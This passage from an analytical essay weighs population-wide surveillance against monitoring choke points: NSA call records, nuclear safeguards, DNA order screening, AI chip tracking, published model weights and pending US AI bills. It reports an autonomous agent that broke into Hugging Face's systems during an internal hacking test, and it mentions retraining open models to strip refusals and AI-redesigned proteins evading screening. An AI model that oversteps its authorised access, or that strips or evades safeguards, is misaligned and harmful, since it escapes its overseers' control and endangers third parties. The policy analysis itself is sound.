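| Software | 7,920 | 8 million | 80 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Officer watches the video | 7,524 | 80,000 | 476 | 1 in 12 |
| Inspector visits | 7,148 | 800 | 852 | 9 in 10 |

The officer's review alone easily meets the standard of a hundred innocent people per plotter, and after the inspector's visit most of the remaining suspects are guilty. This is a good answer to the claim that the base rate makes surveillance hopeless. But each check lets some plotters go, and the number missed rises from 80 to 852. Staged checks suit a danger where catching nine attackers in ten would be a success. For an engineered plague, every stage would have to keep nearly all the plotters under suspicion, and so would clear fewer innocent people.

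Repeated observation can improve both figures at once. Suppose the software has only a 50 per cent chance of flagging a plotter on any given day, and police act against anyone it flags on at least three days out of ten. If each day's result is independent, police would act against about 7,560 plotters and fewer than 1,000 innocent people in each ten-day period. The software would have many more chances to flag plotters who need months to prepare. With thirteen independent chances at 50 per cent each, it would flag, on average, all but one of the 8,000 at least once.

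The errors would not be independent, because a vaccine researcher whose work looks suspicious on Monday will probably do the same work on Tuesday. If one innocent person in 10,000 had a job or hobby that set off the software nearly every day, the three-day test would flag 800,000 innocent people, more than a hundred for each plotter. The software would also keep missing a plotter who had learned to keep his hands out of the camera's view. An officer who watches the same video may make the same mistakes, so the second check needs different evidence, such as a laboratory's licence or its orders. Police could set the software to ignore licensed researchers, but that exemption would have covered Bruce Ivins, whom the Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters.

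### Too few plots to learn from

Software usually learns to recognize something from many examples of it. Jeff Jonas, an IBM scientist, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, argue in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that terrorism provides too few. They point out that models of card fraud draw on many thousands of known cases a year, while attempts at terrorism are few and differ in planning and execution. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* counts 121 jihadist plots against the country between 1993 and 2017, and 314 in selected allied countries. That is 435 examples in 25 years for the best-documented kind of terrorism, and plots to kill millions are far rarer.

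Without examples, the software could look for unusual behaviour instead. Jonas and Harper object that terrorists could escape notice by acting as normally as possible, and that everyone is unusual in some way. If the software checked 100 unrelated habits and flagged anyone in the most unusual 1 per cent for any of them, it would flag 63 per cent of the population.

They also describe how Hank Asher, the owner of the information company Seisint, searched commercial data for the hijackers soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He looked for people in the United States with characteristics that he thought might suggest ties to terrorists, including ethnicity and religion. His first search produced 32,000 names. He eventually drew up a list of the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, and five of them were hijackers.

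Jonas and Harper treat Asher's list as a failure because more than 99 per cent of the names were wrong, even though he already knew who had attacked and how. Its false alarm rate was still impressively low. In a population of nearly 300 million, 1,195 innocent people is about one in 250,000, and the FBI could have looked into 1,200 people. An unnamed data miner at the National Security Agency (NSA), quoted second-hand on the consultant's blog Abbott Analytics (2010), similarly argued that being right 1 per cent of the time is much better than guessing. But Asher's list missed 14 of the 19 hijackers, and the decisive objection is that he would not have known which characteristics to choose before the attacks. A list based on ethnicity and religion would also have been useless against the anthrax letters a few weeks later, if Ivins sent them.

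Jonas and Harper would rather start from known suspects and follow their connections. Two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were suspects before the attacks. The San Diego telephone directory listed al-Hazmi's name and address. The FBI gave the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead before and had 30 days to open a case. Several of the other hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers or credit cards, so a determined search for the two men might have exposed more of the group. The method works well against groups with known members, but investigators can't use it to find a loner whom nobody suspects.

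Early screening of individuals has a similar limit. RAND (2017) found that 87 per cent of the planners and perpetrators it examined had lived in the United States for a long time. It concluded that officials would need "the bureaucratic equivalent of divine foresight" to predict that a young teenager would become a terrorist more than 12 years later. Continuous surveillance could in principle detect the change as it happened, but only if the person's new behaviour looked different from everyone else's.

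A more promising idea is to look for activities that are more common than attacks. A document on the website of the digital rights group EFF recommends that data miners try to predict lower-level activities, such as running front businesses or recruiting, and use the results to decide where analysts should look. Suppose that one person in 10,000 worked in an unlicensed laboratory, and that these 800,000 people included all 8,000 plotters. The base rate in that group would be 1 per cent, the same as for stolen cards, and ten of every 11 people flagged would be plotters. Companies that screen DNA orders rely on a similar principle. The calculation fails if some plotters work in licensed laboratories or don't need a laboratory.

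### The NSA's telephone records

The closest real test of watching a whole population for terrorists began in late 2001, when the NSA started collecting records of nearly all calls from certain United States telephone companies. The records included numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. From 2006 the NSA collected them under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, and the public learned of the programme in 2013 when Edward Snowden leaked documents. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent federal body with access to classified material, then examined how the programme worked and what it had achieved.

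Each NSA search of the records started from one phone number, and one of 22 officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was connected to terrorism. Analysts could then see the numbers that had been in contact with it, those numbers' contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single suspicious number would lead to just over a million others.

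The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board acknowledged three advantages of collecting call records in bulk in advance. An analyst could retrieve a suspect's records almost at once, whereas a subpoena might take days. The records went back five years, while companies had to keep theirs for only 18 months. Analysts could also see indirect links between suspects. If a suspect called an unknown person whose calls looked ordinary, investigators might have no reason to request that person's records and might never learn that the person was also calling another suspect.

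After the leaks, intelligence officials listed 54 counterterrorism events in which this programme or another, which targeted foreigners overseas under Section 702 of a surveillance law, had "contributed to a success story". Twelve of them involved Section 215. The board examined these 12 cases and sorted the help that the records had given, with some cases falling into more than one group:

| What the telephone records did | Cases |
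|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects | 7 |
| Helped to set priorities in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Arguably identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Directly contributed to discovering a plot | 0 |
| Directly contributed to disrupting an attack | 0 |

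The one newly identified suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist group and was not planning an attack. The board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. The board knew of no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In nearly all the cases, the records had only confirmed what the FBI had learned independently.

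Intelligence officials replied that analysts combine many sources, so they can rarely credit one source alone with stopping a plot. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board agreed that a tool could be valuable without ever providing the decisive clue. It therefore asked whether investigators could have achieved the same results by less intrusive means, and found little evidence that the programme was needed. That is a fair test of a programme that collects almost everybody's records, and the board could see secret evidence that outside critics could not.

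Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Under a new programme, the companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain the contacts of particular suspicious numbers from them. In 2020, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that this programme had led to only 15 intelligence reports and had given the FBI unique information in just two instances. The board attributed these results partly to changes in technology since the first programme. A much more intrusive system could also become outdated, because plotters would change their habits once they knew what it recorded.

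### How investigators discovered real plots

In *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, Bergen, Sterman and colleagues (2014) at the New America Foundation, a research organization in Washington, worked backward from the cases of 225 people, mostly in the United States, whom the authorities had charged or killed since September 11, 2001. All were linked to or inspired by al-Qaeda or similar groups. The researchers used court records and news reports to work out how each investigation had begun.

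| How the case began | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tip from the family or community | 40 | 17.8% |
| Informant | 36 | 16.0% |
| Report of suspicious activity | 19 | 8.4% |
| Other intelligence, such as from the CIA or FBI | 18 | 8.0% |
| NSA surveillance of any kind | 17 | 7.5% |
| Routine law enforcement | 12 | 5.3% |
| The extremist publicized his own activity | 9 | 4.0% |
| Nobody prevented the plot before an incident | 12 | 5.3% |
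| Unclear | 62 | 27.6% |

Bulk telephone records accounted for only four of the 17 NSA cases. The people in all four cases belonged to one group, centered on Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. The NSA gave the FBI his number in October 2007, and the FBI waited two months before monitoring his calls. That delay weakens the argument that investigators needed the database to act quickly.

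Benjamin Wittes (2014) defended the agencies in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*, arguing that American criminal cases are the wrong place to look for a foreign intelligence agency's achievements. Its best operations might disrupt a plot overseas without producing an American indictment, and prosecutors tend to present evidence from the FBI even when the NSA supplied the first lead. He also objected to counting only how investigations began. After a bombing, for example, telephone records might show whether the bombers had accomplices abroad. Finally, 24 of the 105 incidents in the database occurred before 2006, when the courts first approved the programme under Section 215.

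These objections make the count a poor measure of the NSA's work as a whole. They are strongest for Section 702, which was meant to monitor foreigners overseas. They are much weaker for the telephone records, because the NSA collected those largely to find connections inside the United States, and because the oversight board reached a similar conclusion with access to the secret evidence. Geoffrey Stone, a member of the panel that reviewed the programmes for President Obama, called the difference between the two programmes "night and day", according to Bergen and colleagues. Wittes's bombing example also supports keeping records to investigate an attack afterwards rather than to prevent it.

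*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011), which covers a wider range of terrorists, supports the same conclusion. It examines 86 plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009, of which the authorities foiled 68, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. Clues from law enforcement or the public exposed more than 80 per cent of the foiled plots. Tips from the public and informants stopped about 40 per cent of plots, and police discovered nearly one in five while investigating seemingly ordinary crimes. Strom and colleagues therefore recommended good relations with local communities and warned against ethnic or religious profiling, which could make people less willing to come forward. Universal surveillance might also reduce the number of tips if it made people distrust the police.

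Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, found that investigators usually stop plots by obtaining very precise information about particular groups, most often through ground-level domestic investigations. Skilled analysts who connect subtle clues in masses of data play a smaller part than people often think.

All these studies share a weakness that the Belfer Center points out. Intelligence successes get less publicity than failures, and several widely used databases leave out foiled plots. Some successes may stay secret for decades. The studies also describe a world without universal cameras, so they cannot show how many plots such cameras would have revealed. They do show that cheaper and less intrusive methods already find many of the plots that a government might want the cameras to find.

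Those methods work less well against people who act alone. Strom and colleagues found that lone plotters carried out their attacks nearly twice as often as groups did. A lone plotter has no accomplice who might become an informant, and he may tell nobody his plans. Continuous video would therefore add most where tips are scarce. It would also need to cover people with many different ideologies. *Terrorist Plots Against the United States* (Strom, Hollywood and Pope, 2016), a later study of 150 plots between 1995 and 2012, attributed almost 40 per cent to al-Qaeda and related movements and about another 40 per cent to white supremacists and anti-government militias.

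### Crime prediction and chatbot users

Ordinary crime is common enough to give clearer statistics. From 2008, German telephone companies had to keep everyone's call records for six months, until the Constitutional Court struck down the law in March 2010. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for criminal law in Freiburg compared the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes for which police identify a suspect, with and without the records. They found no sign that keeping the records had raised the rate or that losing them had lowered it. But two years is a short period, and call records matter in only some investigations, so police might have used them to solve several serious cases without visibly changing the national figures.

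In 2013, Chicago's police began using a list of 426 people to predict who would become involved in shootings. The algorithm that produced it relied heavily on whom each person had been arrested with. In 2016, researchers led by Jessica Saunders reported that people on the list were no less likely than similar people off it to become victims of shootings or homicides, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. One explanation is that officers used the list to find suspects after shootings instead of to prevent them. The results depended on the officers' response as much as on the algorithm, because even a perfect prediction prevents nothing if nobody knows how to act on it. Chicago later abandoned the programme. The city had roughly 2,000 shooting victims a year among 2.7 million people, which made them hundreds of times as common as the plotters in the example.

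AI companies now face a similar problem, because some people discuss violent plans with chatbots. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when users appear to be planning to harm others, its systems send the conversations to human reviewers, who may refer a case to the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. This is a staged check like the one in the table. If a billion people used chatbots and one in a million were planning an attack, software with the same accuracy as in the example would flag 990 plotters and about a million innocent users for review. Novelists, worried relatives and people venting anger could all write alarming messages.

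A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 showed that a high threshold for reporting users to the police can miss a real attacker. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June over violent content and had considered telling the police, but decided that the case did not meet its standard of a credible and imminent threat. Judging that policy requires knowing how many other users had written similar things and harmed nobody, even though the referral seems obviously right in hindsight. A lower threshold would have been sensible if there were ten such users, but the police could hardly have investigated 100,000. Chatbot companies also see only what people choose to type, and a careful plotter could run an open-weight model on his own computer, where no company would review the conversation.

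### From ordinary plots to mass destruction

Plots of mass destruction are too rare for anyone to measure directly how well surveillance finds them. If one occurs every 20 years on average, even a perfect system has about a 70 per cent chance of having none to find in seven years, so a lack of successes proves little. But the NSA's programme had dozens of smaller plots to find, and the board knew of none that the programme had helped to discover. The programme's defenders would need to explain why it would do better against a rarer and probably more careful attacker.

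The stakes affect the comparison too. Few people would collect a whole country's telephone records to stop a taxi driver from sending $8,500 abroad, but many would do so to save a billion lives. If a programme had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of preventing a billion deaths, it would save 100,000 lives a year on average. But nobody knows whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in 10 billion, and at one in 10 billion the programme would save an average of one life every ten years.

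A good record against ordinary terrorism would also be inadequate when the stakes are this high. The authorities foiled 79 per cent of the plots that Strom and colleagues studied. At that rate, they would have less than a 10 per cent chance of stopping all of ten independent attempts to release a civilization-ending pathogen. Traditional policing therefore cannot simply take over the task that Bostrom gives to the panopticon, but no surveillance programme with a public record comes close to the required 99.9875 per cent either.

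The panopticon would collect far more than telephone numbers, and better AI could extract more from that data, so the failure of the telephone programme does not show that continuous video would fail. Software might also learn to recognize the physical steps in making a weapon without hundreds of past plots to learn from. Thousands of lawful laboratories could supply examples of people growing viruses, although the software could not learn from these how to recognize the work's purpose.

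However, missing data is not always the main obstacle. Japanese police suspected Aum Shinrikyo months before it attacked the Tokyo subway, so more surveillance would have done little to protect passengers unless the police had also acted faster on what they knew.

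## Watching materials, machines and services instead of people

The authorities learned of Larry Wayne Harris's order for plague bacteria without any cameras, because he had to buy from a supplier and an employee there had doubts. The supplier was a choke point, meaning a scarce material, machine or service that a dangerous project needs and that officials can monitor without watching everyone. Control at a choke point comes before the harm, as it would in the panopticon, but it affects only the people who handle that material, machine or service.

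Watching materials, machines and services works well under four conditions. The item must be necessary for an attack, or attackers will do without it. It must be scarce, so that officials have only a few suppliers to supervise. Making, moving or using it must leave signs that an inspector can detect. It must have few lawful users, because each of them could cause a false alarm.

The last condition matters because of base rates. If ten of a material's 10,000 customers were plotters, about half of the software's flags would be correct when it screened those customers, compared with only one in a thousand if it screened the whole world.

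| Item | Necessary | Scarce | Detectable | Few lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Yes, for any nuclear bomb | Yes | Usually, because the plants are large | Yes |
| DNA made to order | For many engineered pathogens, but not for natural ones | Less so as machines spread | At the company that makes it | No |
| Advanced AI chips | For training the largest models | Few makers, many owners | In large clusters | No |
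| Glass, metal and a battery | Yes, for Bostrom's imaginary bomb | No | No | No |

Bostrom calls such measures "partial protection" against a limited set of black balls. His examples are background checks on staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling the machines that make it. The protection is partial because a government has to know about a danger before it can choose what to watch, and because some dangers may involve nothing suitable to watch. For example, inspectors could never have counted all the glass and batteries that could be used in Bostrom's imaginary bomb.

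### Counting uranium and plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the most developed system of this kind. States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to accept inspections, known as safeguards. Each state reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors compare the reports with each plant's records, weigh and sample the material, and leave cameras and seals to show whether anyone has moved it between visits.

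The central calculation would suit any warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 60 should have 90 left. If inspectors measure 88, two kilograms are unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen them, they may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong.

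The agency measures missing material against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out that somebody could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The agency also sets a detection time, the longest that should pass between a diversion and its discovery. The traditional goals are one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts.

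This system works less well at large plants. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. With a measurement error of 1 per cent, the typical error in a yearly balance would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors could notice a diversion 95 per cent of the time, with false alarms 5 per cent of the time, only if the missing amount were at least about 3.3 times the typical error, or 264 kilograms. Monthly balances would reduce this to 22 kilograms, which is still nearly three significant quantities. At such a plant, the agency therefore needs cameras, seals and instruments that monitor the process itself, as well as bookkeeping.

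Iraq exposed a different weakness by secretly working on enrichment outside its declared sites, including in other buildings at a research centre that inspectors visited. It had joined the treaty and opened the declared sites to inspectors, who correctly found that no declared material was missing. The extent of the secret work became clear only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a stronger model agreement that states can decline to sign. It lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and collect dust that may carry traces of undeclared work.

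In North Korea, the inspectors did find the problem. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single campaign, but the agency's samples suggested several campaigns, and therefore probably more plutonium. In 1993, North Korea refused an inspection of two suspected waste sites. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for some years, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had warned of the problem 13 years before the test, but other governments had no reliable way to make an unwilling state comply.

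Iran poses both problems. In 2002 an exiled opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran had not declared. A 2015 agreement limited enrichment and let inspectors monitor even the production of centrifuges, but the United States left it in 2018 and Iran gradually exceeded the limits. When Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran then suspended cooperation, and inspectors could no longer verify where the material was. A state with uranium enriched to 60 per cent may need only weeks to enrich it further for a weapon, so even monthly inspections might give little warning.

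Despite these failures, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is believed to have had one. Safeguards are only part of the reason, since alliances, export controls and the difficulty of enrichment also helped. Safeguards are also cheap. The agency's regular budget for them is below 200 million euros a year, around a five-thousandth of what Bostrom's tags would cost. But they are designed to catch governments that divert material. Each state is responsible for guarding its material against theft, and the nine nuclear-armed states keep their military stocks outside the system.

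### Screening orders for DNA

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies instead of making it. They send a sequence of letters, and the company builds the molecule and posts it to them. The company can make two checks. A customer check establishes who is ordering, whether the institution exists and whether the buyer has a plausible reason. Sequence screening compares the order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, an expert looks at the order and may ask the customer to explain it, which a vaccine laboratory can usually do but an invented company probably can't.

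In 2006 a journalist from *The Guardian* ordered a short fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London home. Three years later several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen both the sequences ordered and the customers ordering them. The members have estimated that they hold about 80 per cent of the market, but that does not mean they stop 80 per cent of attackers, because an attacker who knows which companies do not screen can order from one of them.

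Screening also misses some dangerous sequences. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists showed that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often failed to recognize them. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Screeners will have to keep updating it as design tools improve.

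The law has moved more slowly than the technology. In the United States, a 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, but they missed the deadline. The framework was a condition of federal funding, so it did not bind suppliers selling to private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 to make screening compulsory. The European Commission proposed a similar duty in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Britain's guidance of October 2024 covers both checks but is voluntary. Under voluntary rules, a careful supplier bears the cost of screening and may lose impatient customers to a careless one, which is a good reason to require every supplier to screen.

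Benchtop synthesizers print DNA in the user's own laboratory, so no outside company needs to see the order. Errors limit the length of the strands they can print reliably. If a machine adds each letter correctly 99.5 per cent of the time, 37 per cent of 200-letter strands will be perfect, but fewer than 1 per cent of 1,000-letter strands will. The smallpox genome has about 186,000 letters, so building it from short pieces would take a great deal of skilled assembly, though better machines would reduce that work.

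Manufacturers of DNA synthesizers could check buyers and build in screening that blocks dangerous sequences, much as George Church proposed. They could also require online approval before each job. An owner with enough time and skill might disable these controls, but a customer who orders DNA from a supplier can't tamper with the supplier's computer. This is the main advantage of selling DNA as a service, which Bostrom prefers. The drawback is that a few companies would see every laboratory's unpublished designs and could charge more for the work.

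If Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, screening DNA orders would not have stopped him, because he already had a flask of anthrax. Attackers can also look for pathogens in animals, soil or poorly guarded collections. Screening DNA orders is therefore much more useful against new or extinct viruses than against pathogens that already exist in many places.

### Chips, data centres and training runs

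Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, and the chips that perform them come from only a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training runs. An H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so a run of that size would take one chip almost 8,000 years, or 30,000 chips about 97 days. With their cooling and other equipment, those chips would draw around 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer of them, but would still find it hard to hide such a project from an electricity company.

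Officials could register each advanced chip at the factory and record every later sale. Inspectors could visit large data centres and compare the chips there with the register. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could identify customers who use a great deal of it, and developers could report large training runs. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to notify the Commission when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

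Counting chips does not reveal what they are computing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are working on. The developer would later show inspectors how its declared training had produced those records. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a developer used 1 per cent of its chips for a forbidden run, a random check of 300 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one used for that run. The method needs secure hardware, and it fails if the forbidden run uses unregistered chips.

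American export controls depend on knowing where a chip goes after its first sale, and some chips seem to end up where they are not allowed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped to supply restricted chips to China. Congressional leaders have agreed to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence legislation, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bills, says one aim is to tag exported chips so that officials can tell which country they are in. A tag would make smuggling harder, but it would not show whether someone in an approved country was renting the chips to a forbidden customer over the internet.

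How much of this machinery a government needs depends on what it wants to prevent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares several futures for AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes the present course will probably end in human extinction. In their "Light-Touch" future, private companies continue to develop AI and governments interfere little. In the future they favour, governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use it for a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium, possibly lasting decades, on the most advanced systems.

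Barnett and Scher rate the Light-Touch future as high-risk for loss of control and misuse, and medium-risk for war and for the lock-in of a harmful regime. They rate a Halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium-risk for lock-in. These ratings are their judgments, and the low ones assume that governments have managed to put a Halt in place. They list the difficulty of doing so as a separate drawback. A fair comparison would also count the chance that a Halt fails halfway, for example if one country trains AI in secret while the others have stopped.

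The case for building the Off Switch is stronger than the case for using it now. Someone who thinks AI will probably be safe could still want governments to be able to stop it in case it isn't. Barnett and Scher argue that the same ability would help against terrorism and international instability. But inspectors, registers and secure chips take years to set up, and their research questions include what computing power to monitor after a Halt and how to make sure that known chips are not being used to break it.

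A draft treaty that the institute published in November 2025 would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It would also require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and keep it in a monitored facility. A cluster at that limit would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so an unregistered cluster could not quickly complete a prohibited run. But a limit this low would put many more lawful users under inspection, since 16 H100s cost roughly half a million dollars and many universities and ordinary companies have more.

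The draft's limits are so low because the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. If better methods cut it by two-thirds each year, a model that took 30,000 chips to train would take 10,000 after a year, about 1,100 after three and about 40 after six. Inspectors can find 30,000 chips by looking for large buildings with unusual power supplies, but 40 would fit in a few cabinets in an office.

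Fixed legal thresholds become outdated in the same way. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order shutdowns, applies only to systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At $2 per chip-hour, the run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $139 million. A year later, at the same rate of progress, an equally capable model would cost about $46 million and fall outside the law. Regulators could lower the threshold regularly or base it on what a model can do. But lower thresholds cover more lawful users, and tests of ability usually come after training, when the dangerous model already exists.

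Barnett and Scher see a related danger if countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. This arrangement is stable only while rivals can detect the projects, which is fairly easy when training takes many thousands of advanced chips. If training came to need far fewer chips, inspectors and saboteurs would no longer be able to detect the projects.

### Models that anyone can download

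A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in an ordinary computer file. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a developer publishes the file, people can copy it to any number of computers. Nobody has a list of the copies, and they remain even if the developer deletes the original.

A company that keeps an AI model's weights on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts and correct a fault for every user at once. If it publishes the weights, it loses these powers over the copies people download. Users can also retrain the model to stop it refusing dangerous requests, with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. A model that needed tens of thousands of chips to train may run on one or two servers, so inspectors who could find the training run are unlikely to find every user.

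Stealing a model has the same effect as publishing it. Inventory checks can reveal a theft of uranium or plutonium because the stock comes up short, but they can't reveal that someone has copied a model, because the original file is still there. Security therefore has to stop the copy from leaving.

Published weights also have benefits. Outside researchers can study the model directly, small companies can build on it, and users can keep their data on their own machines, beyond the reach of the developer and the police. For most models these benefits probably outweigh the harm. Barnett and Scher are concerned about highly capable models, which could help malicious people make biological weapons. They expect developers to release such models by default in a Light-Touch world, and they doubt that investment in defences would keep up, because biological weapons seem much easier to use than to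 defend against.

Publishing an AI model leaves the other choke points in place. Someone can learn a laboratory procedure from the model but still needs the DNA, the cells and the equipment. Screening DNA orders therefore becomes more valuable as dangerous knowledge spreads. This approach works only for physical weapons, because a model that writes destructive software provides everything an attacker needs except a target.

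### When the American bills would step in

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most advanced AI models, and none was law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mostly in who tests the models and how early the government steps in. The government would step in latest under a draft that the AI company Anthropic has circulated in Congress.

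| Proposal | Who tests the models | When it mainly steps in |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | During development and use, with a power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | Before release, which needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | During development, before internal use and before release, with liability after harm |
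| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the companies may pay | Just before harm, once the government has shown a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

The FRONTIER Act relies on developers to explain and check their own work. The July 2026 version would require them to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which promotes independent testing and welcomed the bill, wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a risk reached that point.

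Trahan's November revision would keep stronger state laws, which the July version would have displaced. It still has no binding federal safety standards, so its results would depend heavily on the testing organizations. Under the July version, the government would license these organizations and could revoke a licence if their work proved unreliable. This applies after-harm enforcement to the testers, with the usual weakness that the first serious mistake might be the catastrophe.

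Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. On paper, the administration's system is voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that President Trump's executive order of 2 June provides for government access to models for up to 30 days before wider sharing and rules out compulsory licensing. Another House bill, the American AI Security Act, would require a 30-day review involving the National Security Agency, which could be extended by 30 days. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. That protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency would approve models by default.

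Checks before release can come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal test of hacking ability and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might not have applied to this breach.

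The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before release, and models would have to meet federal standards. The regulator could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grew or the inputs it used to develop them, and to keep humans overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The limit on inputs is the part of the bill closest to a choke point, since computing power is easier to measure than how dangerous a model is. According to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, California's governor has recommended a similar cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research done by AI.

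Testing before internal use would not fully solve the problem that Hugging Face had, because a model can do harm during the test itself. The draft's other provisions would partly fill this gap. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which suits a break-in whose cost a large company can pay. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Representative Sara Jacobs, also includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months. If training costs fell by two-thirds a year, they would drop by about four-fifths in that time.

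Anthropic's draft bill would apply to relatively small harms but require a high degree of certainty about them. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives these details in its summary of Politico's account of the leaked text. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the government would have to prove the risk to a court.

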